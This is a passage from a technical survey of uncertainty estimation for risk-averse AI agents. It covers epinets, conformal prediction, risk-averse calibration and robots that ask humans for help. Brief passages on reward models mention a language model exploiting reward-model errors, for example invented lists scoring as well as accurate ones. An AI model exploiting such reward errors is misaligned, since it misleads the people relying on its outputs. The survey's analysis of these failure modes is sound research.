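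Bayesian low-rank adapters are a compromise for large language models that treats only the adapters' weights as uncertain. Even this requires approximations, because a rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, and their full covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. The adapters can respond to differences that the last layer no longer encodes, but not to information that the fixed network discarded before it reached them.

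The same limit matters for reward models. A designer could put a Bayesian last layer on a reward model and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each score, which would lower the scores of answers with unusual features. But if the features encode that an answer is a confident, well-organized list and not whether its items are true, an invented list gets the same score and penalty as an accurate one. Training a language model against that reward would not favor the accurate list, however large the penalty.

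## Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

A prediction about a single event can't show whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Suppose one coin is fair, while another has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both. The coins differ only in predictions about more than one toss:

| Coin | Heads once | Heads twice | Heads, after one head |
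|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

One toss of the trick coin shows how all later tosses will land, so an agent should test it once before betting, or ask someone who has. Testing the fair coin doesn't help the agent predict later tosses.

A joint prediction assigns a probability to several outcomes together, while an ordinary network only gives a probability for each outcome separately. Multiplying these probabilities treats the outcomes as independent, which is right for the fair coin but wrong for the trick coin. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses a similar pair of coins to introduce a benchmark for joint predictions.

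### Joint log-loss

The log-loss of a prediction is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened. Joint log-loss applies the same formula to a batch of $\tau$ outcomes:

$$-\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$$

If the trick coin lands heads ten times, a model that multiplies its single-toss predictions has a joint log-loss of $10\ln 2$, or 6.9 nats. A model that assigns 1/2 to ten heads and 1/2 to ten tails has a joint log-loss of 0.7 nats. Both models have the same loss on any single toss predicted alone.

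*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that many kinds of decision require accurate joint predictions, including sequences of decisions in which the agent learns as it acts. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that perfect single predictions can still be useless. In the simplest version of its example, an agent bets on two tosses of the trick coin and gets a reward of 1 if exactly one bet is right. Betting on heads once and tails once always wins. But an agent that treats the tosses as independent calculates an expected reward of 1/2 for every pair of bets, so it has no reason to prefer the winning pairs. If it picks at random, it wins half the time.

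Accurate joint predictions, by contrast, are sufficient for good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that maximizes expected reward under the joint prediction $\hat P$ falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)}$$

where $P$ is the correct joint prediction given the available data. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the shortfall to 0.2. Above 0.5 nats the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

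The bound holds only for inputs where the divergence is small, so a low joint log-loss on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee good decisions in unfamiliar situations.

### The epistemic index

An epistemic neural network has the form $f(x,z)$, where $x$ is the usual input and $z$ is the epistemic index, which the system draws at random from a fixed distribution. For any one value of $z$, it works like an ordinary network. If its output changes with $z$, the designer interprets the variation as epistemic uncertainty. To make a joint prediction, the system multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes for each value of $z$ and then averages over $z$:

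$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Bigr]$$

A deep ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the index of a randomly chosen member. In the earlier example, five of the ten networks give a pedestrian a 10% chance of stepping out, and the other five give 90%. For two pedestrians in the same situation, the probability that both step out is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. If all ten networks gave 50%, it would be 0.25.

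A Bayesian last layer is also a special case of an epistemic neural network, with $z$ selecting a draw of the final weights. Osband and colleagues prove that any distribution over a network's weights can be written in this form. Not every epistemic neural network corresponds to such a distribution, because its output can vary with $z$ in ways that no change to the original network's weights would produce.

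### The epinet

The epinet, Osband and colleagues' main design, is a small network that adds this variation to an existing one:

$$f(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{trainable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The base network makes the ordinary prediction and supplies features $\phi(x)$, usually from its last hidden layer. The trainable and fixed parts both take these features and the index as input. The fixed part, called the prior network, keeps its random starting weights throughout training. The index is typically a list of 5 to 30 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian.

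Training takes place as follows:

1. The system draws a batch of training examples and a few index values.
2. It runs the base network once on each example and the small networks once for each index value.
3. It adjusts the trainable part so that the total predicts the right label for every index value drawn. Error signals from the epinet do not reach the base network through the features, which Osband and colleagues found makes training more reliable.

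The base network can train alongside the small networks or stay frozen. To make a prediction, the system runs the base network once, then runs the small networks for each index value it needs.

### What keeps the variation from vanishing

The training loss does not reward variation. On a familiar input, the best prediction is the same for every index value, so the trainable part learns to cancel the random variation from the fixed part. It has not been trained to do this on unfamiliar inputs, so some of the variation may remain.

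For example, suppose the index $z$ is a single number, the base network's logit is 2, and the fixed part adds $1.5z$. On a familiar input, the trainable part learns to add $-1.5z$, so the probability is 88% for every $z$. If the trainable part adds nothing on an unfamiliar input, the probability is 62% at $z=-1$ and 97% at $z=1$.

But the trainable part may also add $-1.5z$ on the unfamiliar input, because a network's corrections carry over to inputs with similar features and sometimes to very different ones. The variation then disappears even though the network has no relevant data. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out this lack of distance awareness.

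If outcomes are noisy, the fixed part alone leaves too little variation. Suppose a model has a single weight with a prior variance of 1, and 99 examples each measure it with a noise variance of 1. The correct posterior variance is 1/100. An epinet trained on the same 99 outcomes for every index value would have a variance of 1/10,000, so its standard deviation would be ten times too small. Shifting each training outcome by a random amount that depends on $z$ corrects this, because the epinet then fits slightly different data for each index value. Osband and colleagues prove that with these shifts, a linear epinet converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the index gets longer. For classifiers, they suggest leaving out a random share of the examples for each index value. They did not do this on ImageNet, where identical images nearly always have the same label.

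The designer also has to choose the size of the fixed part. On small synthetic problems, joint predictions got worse when it was too small or too large, and on ImageNet they got worse quickly when it was too large. The training data help little with this choice, as with the prior variance of a Bayesian last layer.

### The ImageNet result

Osband and colleagues added epinets to frozen image classifiers of four sizes and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 networks. The classifiers with epinets had a much lower joint log-loss than the 100-member ensemble, and fewer parameters in total than two ensemble members. Even with 1,000 index values per image, the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation. Predictions for single images were about as good with an epinet as without one.

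The fixed part included 30 small random networks that took the image as input instead of the classifier's features. Predictions for two images with the same features could therefore vary differently with $z$, which is impossible with a Bayesian last layer. But the small networks were random, so they were no more likely to respond to ice on a road than to a change in lighting.

How Osband and colleagues measured joint log-loss matters for a cautious agent. The labels of ten randomly chosen photographs are almost independent, so a joint prediction for them is hardly better than ten single ones. Each test batch therefore contained only two different photographs, repeated to make ten. The researchers acknowledge that someone could design a model to exploit the repetition. They also ran the test with randomly cropped and flipped copies and got similar results.

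In both versions, the test mainly rewards a model for predicting that copies of a photograph have the same label. Since this is nearly always true on ImageNet, a model that treated all its uncertainty as ignorance would score only slightly worse. The result shows that epinets represent this kind of dependence efficiently, but not that their variation is larger on strange photographs than on ordinary ones. The synthetic problems of *The Neural Testbed* include noisy labels, so they better test whether a model separates chance from ignorance. There too, a model with an epinet outperformed a 100-member ensemble while being less than twice the size of one member, but the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

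### Unfamiliar photographs

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, tested the same epinets on three collections of harder images. ImageNet-A contains photographs of familiar classes, selected because a standard classifier mislabeled them. ImageNet-O contains objects outside the training classes, and ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with added effects such as noise and blur.

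| Collection | Clear improvement | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Joint log-loss, calibration | Accuracy, still below 10% |
| ImageNet-O | None | Detection of unknown objects, not much better than chance |
| ImageNet-C | Joint log-loss | Accuracy, log-loss on single images |

Joint log-loss can improve a great deal while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the true class of a photograph a probability of 5%, and the batch contains five copies. If the model treats the copies as independent, its joint log-loss is five times $-\ln 0.05$, or 15 nats. If instead 5% of index values give the true class nearly all the probability and the rest give it none, the joint log-loss is only 3 nats. The second model still picks the wrong class, but it could correct itself after seeing one label. This helps an agent that will receive the label much more than one that has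 to act first.

On ImageNet-O, the ordinary networks and the ensembles were more confident about unknown objects than about familiar ones. The epinets did slightly better but still barely distinguished the two. The detection score was the probability of the most likely class, averaged over index values, so the study did not test whether variation across index values could detect unknown objects. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method needs a stronger prior that allows for unfamiliar inputs, for example through altered training images. They conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" to distribution shift.

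### Meta's test on new videos

The largest tests of epistemic neural networks have used them for exploration. A recommendation system learns whether people like a video only by showing it to them. If the system underestimates a new video's appeal, it may never show the video and so never correct the error. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested an epinet on Facebook Reels, for short videos with fewer than 10,000 views.

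For each request, the system drew one value of $z$ and proposed the videos with the highest predicted scores at that value. This is Thompson sampling, as in the bandit experiments with Bayesian last layers. A video with a moderate but very uncertain score scores high at some values of $z$, so the system occasionally proposed it. A later stage ranked these proposals against others before showing any to users.

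The test lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. The epinet group saw 17% more of these new videos than the control group, and the increase was largest for videos that few people had seen. Likes per view and the share of videos watched to the end also rose. The increase in a broader score for time watched was less clear.

The control group's system had neither the epinet nor the additional base network it was attached to, so some of the improvement may come from a better prediction model rather than from the uncertainty estimate. A third group with the additional base network but no epinet would have separated the two effects. Jeon and colleagues did not report whether the variation in scores matched the actual errors.

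### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much larger application to language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an epistemic neural network to choose which pairs of answers people should compare, so that a reward model could learn from fewer comparisons.

Their reward model uses a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. The index is a whole number from 0 to 100. At 0, the model returns its ordinary score. Each other value selects one of 100 pairs of small networks, one fixed and one trainable, and adds their outputs. This is in effect an ensemble of 100 small heads on a shared network, and it increases the number of parameters by less than 5%. Ensembles that share most of their weights usually disagree too little, but here the fixed random networks add some variation.

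For each prompt, the language model generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and the system requests feedback on the pair for which these predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest.

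With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard method trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but they get this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data.

The uncertainty estimate accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collects all its comparisons on answers from the original language model and only then trains. The new method updates both models after every 64 prompts, so later comparisons use answers from the improved model. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents a collapse in performance that had affected earlier methods of this kind. A version with both changes but no uncertainty estimate did much better than the standard method, though not as well as the full version.

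A reward model simulated all the human choices in the comparisons. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model scored the final answers, so the results don't show whether people would prefer them.

The paper measures success by how often the simulator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. It doesn't report calibration or otherwise compare the spread of the 100 heads with the reward model's errors. The method didn't need calibrated estimates because it used the spread only to rank pairs.

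### Exploration and caution

Successful exploration is evidence that the variation is larger for some uncertain cases than for less uncertain ones. It is weak evidence about safety, partly because an exploring agent gets feedback on the cases it was unsure about. Asghari and colleagues' reward model kept receiving comparisons of the language model's latest answers, so an error that the language model began to exploit could be corrected in the next batch. A cautious agent often gets no such feedback, because it avoids uncertain actions or learns from a fixed dataset.

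As in the bandit experiments, too little variation does less harm to an exploring agent than to a cautious one. If all 100 heads agree on a wrong comparison, the exploring system only misses one useful label. In Meta's test, a bad guess meant at worst that someone saw a video they didn't like. Neither experiment included rare, very harmful outcomes, so an uncertainty estimate could do well in both and still miss the cases that a cautious agent needs to avoid.

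### ERSAC

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) uses an epinet to make an agent cautious. Its method, ERSAC, modifies SAC-N, which uses the lowest estimate in an ensemble for each action. This can be too pessimistic because the lowest estimates for different actions may come from different ensemble members.

Suppose one network estimates the values of actions A and B as 10 and 4, another estimates them as 4 and 10, and the policy chooses each action half the time. SAC-N takes the lower estimate for each action, so it values the policy at 4. But the two networks give the same value for the policy as a whole, which is 7.

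ERSAC therefore keeps a set of plausible combinations of action values and uses the combination that is worst for the current policy. In one version, the set contains all weighted averages of the members' estimates, which gives 7 in the example. Another uses an ellipsoid around the mean estimate. The value of a policy $\pi$, a list of action probabilities, is then

$$\pi^\top\mu - r\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}$$

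where $\mu$ contains the mean action values, $\Sigma$ is their covariance and $r$ is the radius of the ellipsoid. This is a lower confidence bound on the policy's average value. In the example it also gives 7, because the two errors cancel. If the policy always chose A, it would give $7 - 3r$.

An epinet can supply $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ without an ensemble. If its output is linear in $z$, the action values are exactly Gaussian, and the system can compute both quantities without sampling $z$. The designer chooses $r$ so that the ellipsoid contains 90% of this distribution. That makes $r$ 2.1 standard deviations for two actions and 2.8 for four.

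### How ERSAC performed

The researchers varied both the amount of recorded data and the risk attitude of the policy that collected it. Risk attitude affects what gets recorded. For example, a risk-averse operator replaces machines early, so the records contain little about worn ones. To produce the data, they trained risk-seeking, neutral and risk-averse policies and had each take 10% of its actions at random. The table shows scores averaged across the three policies' data on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the neutral data-collecting policy gets 100.

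| Method | CartPole, 1,000 steps of data | LunarLander, 1,000 | LunarLander, 100,000 | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 76 | 69 | 98 | 0.35 |
| Ensemble, weighted averages | 74 | 74 | 100 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble, ellipsoid | 79 | 97 | 104 | 0.56 |
| Epinet, sampled ellipsoid | 79 | 97 | 107 | 0.60 |
| Epinet, direct ellipsoid | 77 | 97 | 106 | 0.10 |

The largest improvement, from 69 to 97 on LunarLander, came from the ellipsoid rather than the epinet, since an ensemble with an ellipsoid did equally well. However, the epinet trained more than five times as fast as that ensemble. The risk attitude behind the data made little difference on this task. With 1,000 steps of data, the direct epinet version scored 97 or 98 for all three attitudes.

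On five Atari video games, the direct epinet version scored 5 to 20 points more than SAC-N. It scored slightly higher than both CQL and IQL (another established offline method) on two games, and slightly lower than the better of them on the other three. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and there were only three runs per game.

ERSAC's sets can also collapse. ERSAC trains the predictions for all index values toward the same target, so if two predictions are 8 and 12 and the target is 10, the loss is lowest when both become 10. The paper notes in a footnote that without additional regularization, the distribution may shrink to a single point estimate. The ellipsoid then has no width, and the agent stops being cautious. The paper's suggested remedies include early stopping and using a prior, as the epinet does. The epinet version also shifts the targets by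 random amounts that depend on $z$. The good scores suggest that the sets didn't fully collapse in these tests, but they don't show that the sets had the right width.

The paper reports no coverage figures, so it's unclear how often the 90% sets contained the true values. It also tested each policy in the environment that produced its data and reported average scores, not how often the spacecraft crashed. So the results are evidence that an epinet can replace an ensemble in a pessimistic algorithm with less computation, but much weaker evidence that it would prevent a disaster after the environment changed.

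### Tests by other groups

The original epinet experiments, the study of unfamiliar photographs and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* come from overlapping teams at DeepMind. The Meta test is more independent, although one of its authors had previously published with Benjamin Van Roy, a co-author of all three DeepMind studies. ERSAC comes from a separate group at HEC Montréal.

Another outside test had mixed results. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) added epinets to GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a reward. The task was to find four small high-reward areas in a grid. On an 8 × 8 grid with 100,000 attempts, the epinet version learned the reward distribution much better than an ordinary GFlowNet or one with an ensemble of output layers. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 attempts,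 it did about as badly as the ordinary version. A modified version found all four areas. It picked one of the fixed random networks for each attempt instead of combining them all, which made it more like an ensemble.

Other researchers have used epistemic neural networks to choose training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used one to select examples for fine-tuning a language model and matched the results of ordinary training while using half as much data. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds an epinet to the language model BERT for a similar purpose. *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the design to language models that confidently state falsehoods, a problem more closely related to caution.

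None of these projects repeats the ImageNet comparison with a 100-member ensemble. A replication would be more useful to designers of cautious agents if it also measured how variation across index values relates to error on unfamiliar inputs, since a low joint log-loss on repeated photographs does not establish that relationship.

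## Conformal prediction as a basis for risk-averse choice

ERSAC sizes its sets using the epinet's own distribution of action values. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from 1999 onward, sizes its sets by comparing a network's predictions with actual outcomes. It uses only the outputs of a trained network, so it works with any of the architectures described so far.

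### Building a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a score that is high when an outcome fits the network's prediction badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to a label.
2. The designer computes the scores of the true outcomes in $n$ calibration cases that the network did not see in training.
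3. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
4. For each new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. For an X-ray to which the network assigns a 70% probability of pneumonia, 18% for COVID-19 and less than 15% for any other label, the set is pneumonia and COVID-19.

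When the outcome is a number, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error in predicted braking distance is 5 meters, every prediction gets an interval of ±5 meters, on ice as well as on dry roads. To make the interval's width vary, the designer can divide each error by an ensemble's standard deviation before ranking the scores. Like other kinds of calibration, this can correct standard deviations that are too small or too large overall, but not an ensemble that is wrong about which predictions are more uncertain.

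### Why the sets cover

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Let $s_1,\dots,s_{99}$ be the calibration scores and $s_{100}$ the score of the new case's true outcome. If the cases are exchangeable, so are the scores, because the network was fixed beforehand. Without ties, $s_{100}$ is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true outcome is in the set exactly when $s_{100}$ is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100. In general it is

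$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

and ties can only raise it.

The coverage guarantee holds however accurate the network is, though a poor network produces larger sets than a good one. The sets are only informative if there are enough calibration cases. With eight cases and a 10% error rate, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to contain every possible outcome. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 cases to avoid this, which makes the method hard to use against rare catastrophes.

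The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. The coverage from any one set varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 cases and about 1.5 points for 400.

### An average over cases

Suppose a method's prediction sets contain the true outcome 95% of the time in nine tenths of cases and 45% of the time in the rest. Its average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so it meets the 90% guarantee. If the remaining tenth are patients with an unusual disease, the sets miss the true outcome for more than half of the patients for whom caution matters most.

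A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage for every individual input. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Vovk and later Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can guarantee this for all distributions of continuous data unless its intervals have infinite expected length. Any input lies in some range so narrow that the dataset probably contains no other input in it. The data would then look the same whatever the outcomes in that range were, so an interval that is valid for every distribution has to include nearly every possible outcome. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that even some weaker versions of the guarantee are difficult to achieve.

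Group-conditional coverage is a compromise in which the designer lists groups in advance and the method guarantees average coverage within each one. If the groups don't overlap, computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases is enough. In the example, this would raise coverage in the neglected tenth from 45% to 90%. But only about ten of the 99 calibration cases would belong to that group, and the method needs at least nine. The designer also has to know which cases are dangerous, so the method offers little protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

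### Controlling other losses

Missing the true outcome is only one kind of loss. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to others, under the name conformal risk control. The system needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes it more cautious, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as caution increases. An example is the share of a patient's tumors that a scan-reading program fails to mark. The designer picks the least cautious setting for which

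$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$. The extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a missed outcome and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses, which again puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score.

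### The best worst case over a set

A prediction set doesn't tell an agent what to do. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that for one kind of risk-averse agent, a simple rule is optimal. The agent chooses an action $a(x)$ for each input, along with a certificate $\nu(x)$, a level of utility that the action should reach. It maximizes the average certificate, subject to

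$$P\bigl(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $u$ is the utility of an action given the outcome. This is an averaged form of value at risk. The optimal agent can take the action with the best worst case over a suitable prediction set:

$$a(x) = \arg\max_a \min_{y\in C(x)} u(a,y)$$

If a set contains the true outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, then the utility of the chosen action is at least its worst case over the set with at least that probability, so the worst case is a valid certificate. Conversely, for any policy $a(x)$ and certificate $\nu(x)$ that meet the constraint, let $C(x)$ contain every outcome $y$ for which $u(a(x),y) \ge \nu(x)$. By the constraint, $C(x)$ contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The worst case of $a(x)$ over $C(x)$ is at least $\nu(x)$, so choosing the action with the best worst case over $C(x)$ does at least as well as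 the original policy. The agent therefore loses nothing by acting on a set alone, provided it is the right set.

In a medical experiment, Kiyani and colleagues used these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

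When the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst-case utilities of the four actions are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the agent chooses the action with a certificate of 7, which is to order more tests. Adding lung opacity to the set leaves the certificate at 7, while adding "normal" lowers it to 4. The smallest set is therefore not always the most useful one.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), looks for the most useful sets:

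1. For each input and each coverage level $t$, it uses the network's probabilities to find the utility that each action reaches with probability at least $t$. It keeps the best action and its utility, $\theta(x,t)$.
2. It divides coverage among inputs by choosing the $t$ that maximizes $\theta(x,t) + \beta t$, where $\beta$ acts as a price for coverage.
3. It finds the lowest $\beta$ that gives enough coverage on the calibration cases together with the new case, trying each possible label for the new case in turn.
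4. It keeps the labels that pass this test and takes the action with the best worst case over them.

Exchangeability again guarantees coverage, even if the network's probabilities are wrong. But the second step allocates coverage to the inputs where it reduces utility least, so coverage for some kinds of patient may fall far below the target. The objective also has value at risk's usual weakness, since outcomes outside the set don't affect the choice, however terrible they are.

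Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with an image network and compared it with an agent that maximized expected utility using recalibrated probabilities. The expected-utility agent took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC reduced this to below 10% at $\alpha$ = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. With these utilities, taking no action has the highest expected value only if the estimated chance of a normal X-ray is above 54%, so the expected-utility agent's probabilities must have been badly wrong for most of these patients. In a second test, on film recommendations, RAC suggested 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%. Each test split a single dataset at random, so neither involved distribution shift.

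### A guarantee for each action

An agent's certificates can meet an average guarantee while often failing for one of its actions. Suppose the agent recommends rest to 90% of patients and surgery to 10%. If its certificates hold for 99% of the first group and 59% of the second, they hold for 95% overall. A surgeon who sees only the second group would be wrong to rely on the 95% figure.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the certificate to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ among the cases where the agent chooses each action:

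$$P\bigl(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X) \mid a(X)=a\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } a$$

Ordinary group-conditional methods can't provide this guarantee, because the groups depend on the prediction sets. If the designer enlarges the prediction sets for patients who would get surgery, some of those patients will get a different recommendation and move to another group. The new algorithm, AC-RAC, therefore gives each action its own weight on coverage and fits all the weights together. The guarantee covers only a finite list of actions. The resulting policy is safe but may not be the best safe policy, unlike in the 2025 result, where the two problems are equivalent.

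Rare actions are difficult to calibrate precisely. Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds the target by at most $K/((n+1)p)$, where $K$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $p$ is the probability that the agent takes the action. With four actions, 999 calibration cases and an action that the agent takes 2% of the time, this bound is 20 percentage points. At a 95% target, it doesn't rule out sets far larger than necessary.

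On the X-rays, with $\alpha$ = 0.05, AC-RAC was the only method tested to reach the target for every action. It made fewer critical errors than RAC, and its average certificate was slightly lower. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never did. On the film data, it again reached the target for both actions, with certificates comparable to RAC's.

The prediction sets were large, averaging 3.37 of the four labels for AC-RAC and 3.25 for RAC. Under the utility table above, any set of two or more labels leads to more tests. If the 2026 experiment used the same utilities, AC-RAC must have ordered tests for at least 79% of patients and RAC for at least 75%. Testing everyone would produce no critical errors, but neither paper includes that policy as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety comes from identifying which patients have uncertain diagnoses.

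### Robots that ask for help

With those utilities, the agent acts on a diagnosis only if the set contains a single label, and otherwise gathers information. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and split conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

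For example, a person might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both options are in the prediction set, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the set leaves out the right one, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the robot's plans.

The steps of a longer task are not exchangeable because each depends on earlier ones, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. A task's score comes from the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step, so one threshold covers the entire sequence. They also adjust the threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labeling 400 examples took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

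The table shows results from real robots:

| Task | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks | Never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, the robot had to ask for help on 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen tasks to produce equally good plans. In the kitchen, KnowNo completed fewer tasks than its target because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed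 at 87%, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time.

Later tests show that a robot can roughly meet its target for average success yet often be wrong when it acts without help. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks that included safety hazards. It succeeded in 84.5% of cases, close to the 85% target, but asked for help in 77.5% of cases, including 51.3% of those where the instruction was clear. When it acted without asking, which is when errors matter most to a person supervising it, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues propose is meant to address this problem.

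Liang and colleagues improved the language model's judgment by showing it worked examples of reasoning about similar tasks. With the same conformal step, the robot asked about only 6.4% of clear instructions, and its error rate when it was certain fell to 21.6%. When the model listed the valid options directly, without a conformal step, that error rate was 3.8% and overall success was 96.5%. This version has no guarantee, but its results suggest that better predictions can matter more than the conformal step.

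In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator and adds the option "none of the above". If only that option remains in the set, the robot asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. They found that raw model probabilities led to too many questions, because an overconfident model sometimes gives the correct option almost no probability and the threshold then has to admit nearly every option. Having the model first list what the user might mean reduced this problem.

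In three tasks, people had to intervene on 5% to 6% of steps, compared with 16% to 27% for a method that triggers intervention when an ensemble's disagreement is high. Disagreement about movements is a poor guide to when help is needed here because there may be several good ways to pick up a cup. The test set had only 40 cases per task, so the measured coverage is imprecise.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on whether the whole task fails, without using prediction sets. A small network predicts how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold changes everything that happens afterward, so a more cautious threshold doesn't always reduce requests or failures, and ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply.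 Instead, Liu and colleagues run the calibration tasks at every candidate threshold and accept the thresholds with so few failures that a true failure rate above the limit is implausible.

Showing that a threshold keeps the failure rate below 20% takes a lot of data. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 tasks would be 1.2%, which is low enough to accept a single threshold at the 5% significance level. With ten candidate thresholds, the significance level for each falls to 0.5%, so even 20 tasks without a failure are not enough.

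In simulation, the method met its success target in 11 of 12 settings and asked for help on 14% to 66% of steps. In the four settings with the strongest robot model, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with help on 49% of steps. Asking for help equally often but at random raised success to only 65.5%, so the uncertainty score accounts for most of the gain. The targets were modest, between 35% and 80%, and the "expert" that gave help was another trained network that could also make mistakes.

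### Chance or ignorance

Like any prediction about a single event, a prediction set doesn't show whether its uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. A 90% set for the next toss has to contain both heads and tails for the fair coin, and also for the trick coin that has two heads or two tails, without knowing which. An agent that asks for help whenever its set has two outcomes will ask about fair coins, where nobody can help, and about ambiguous bowls, where the user knows the answer.

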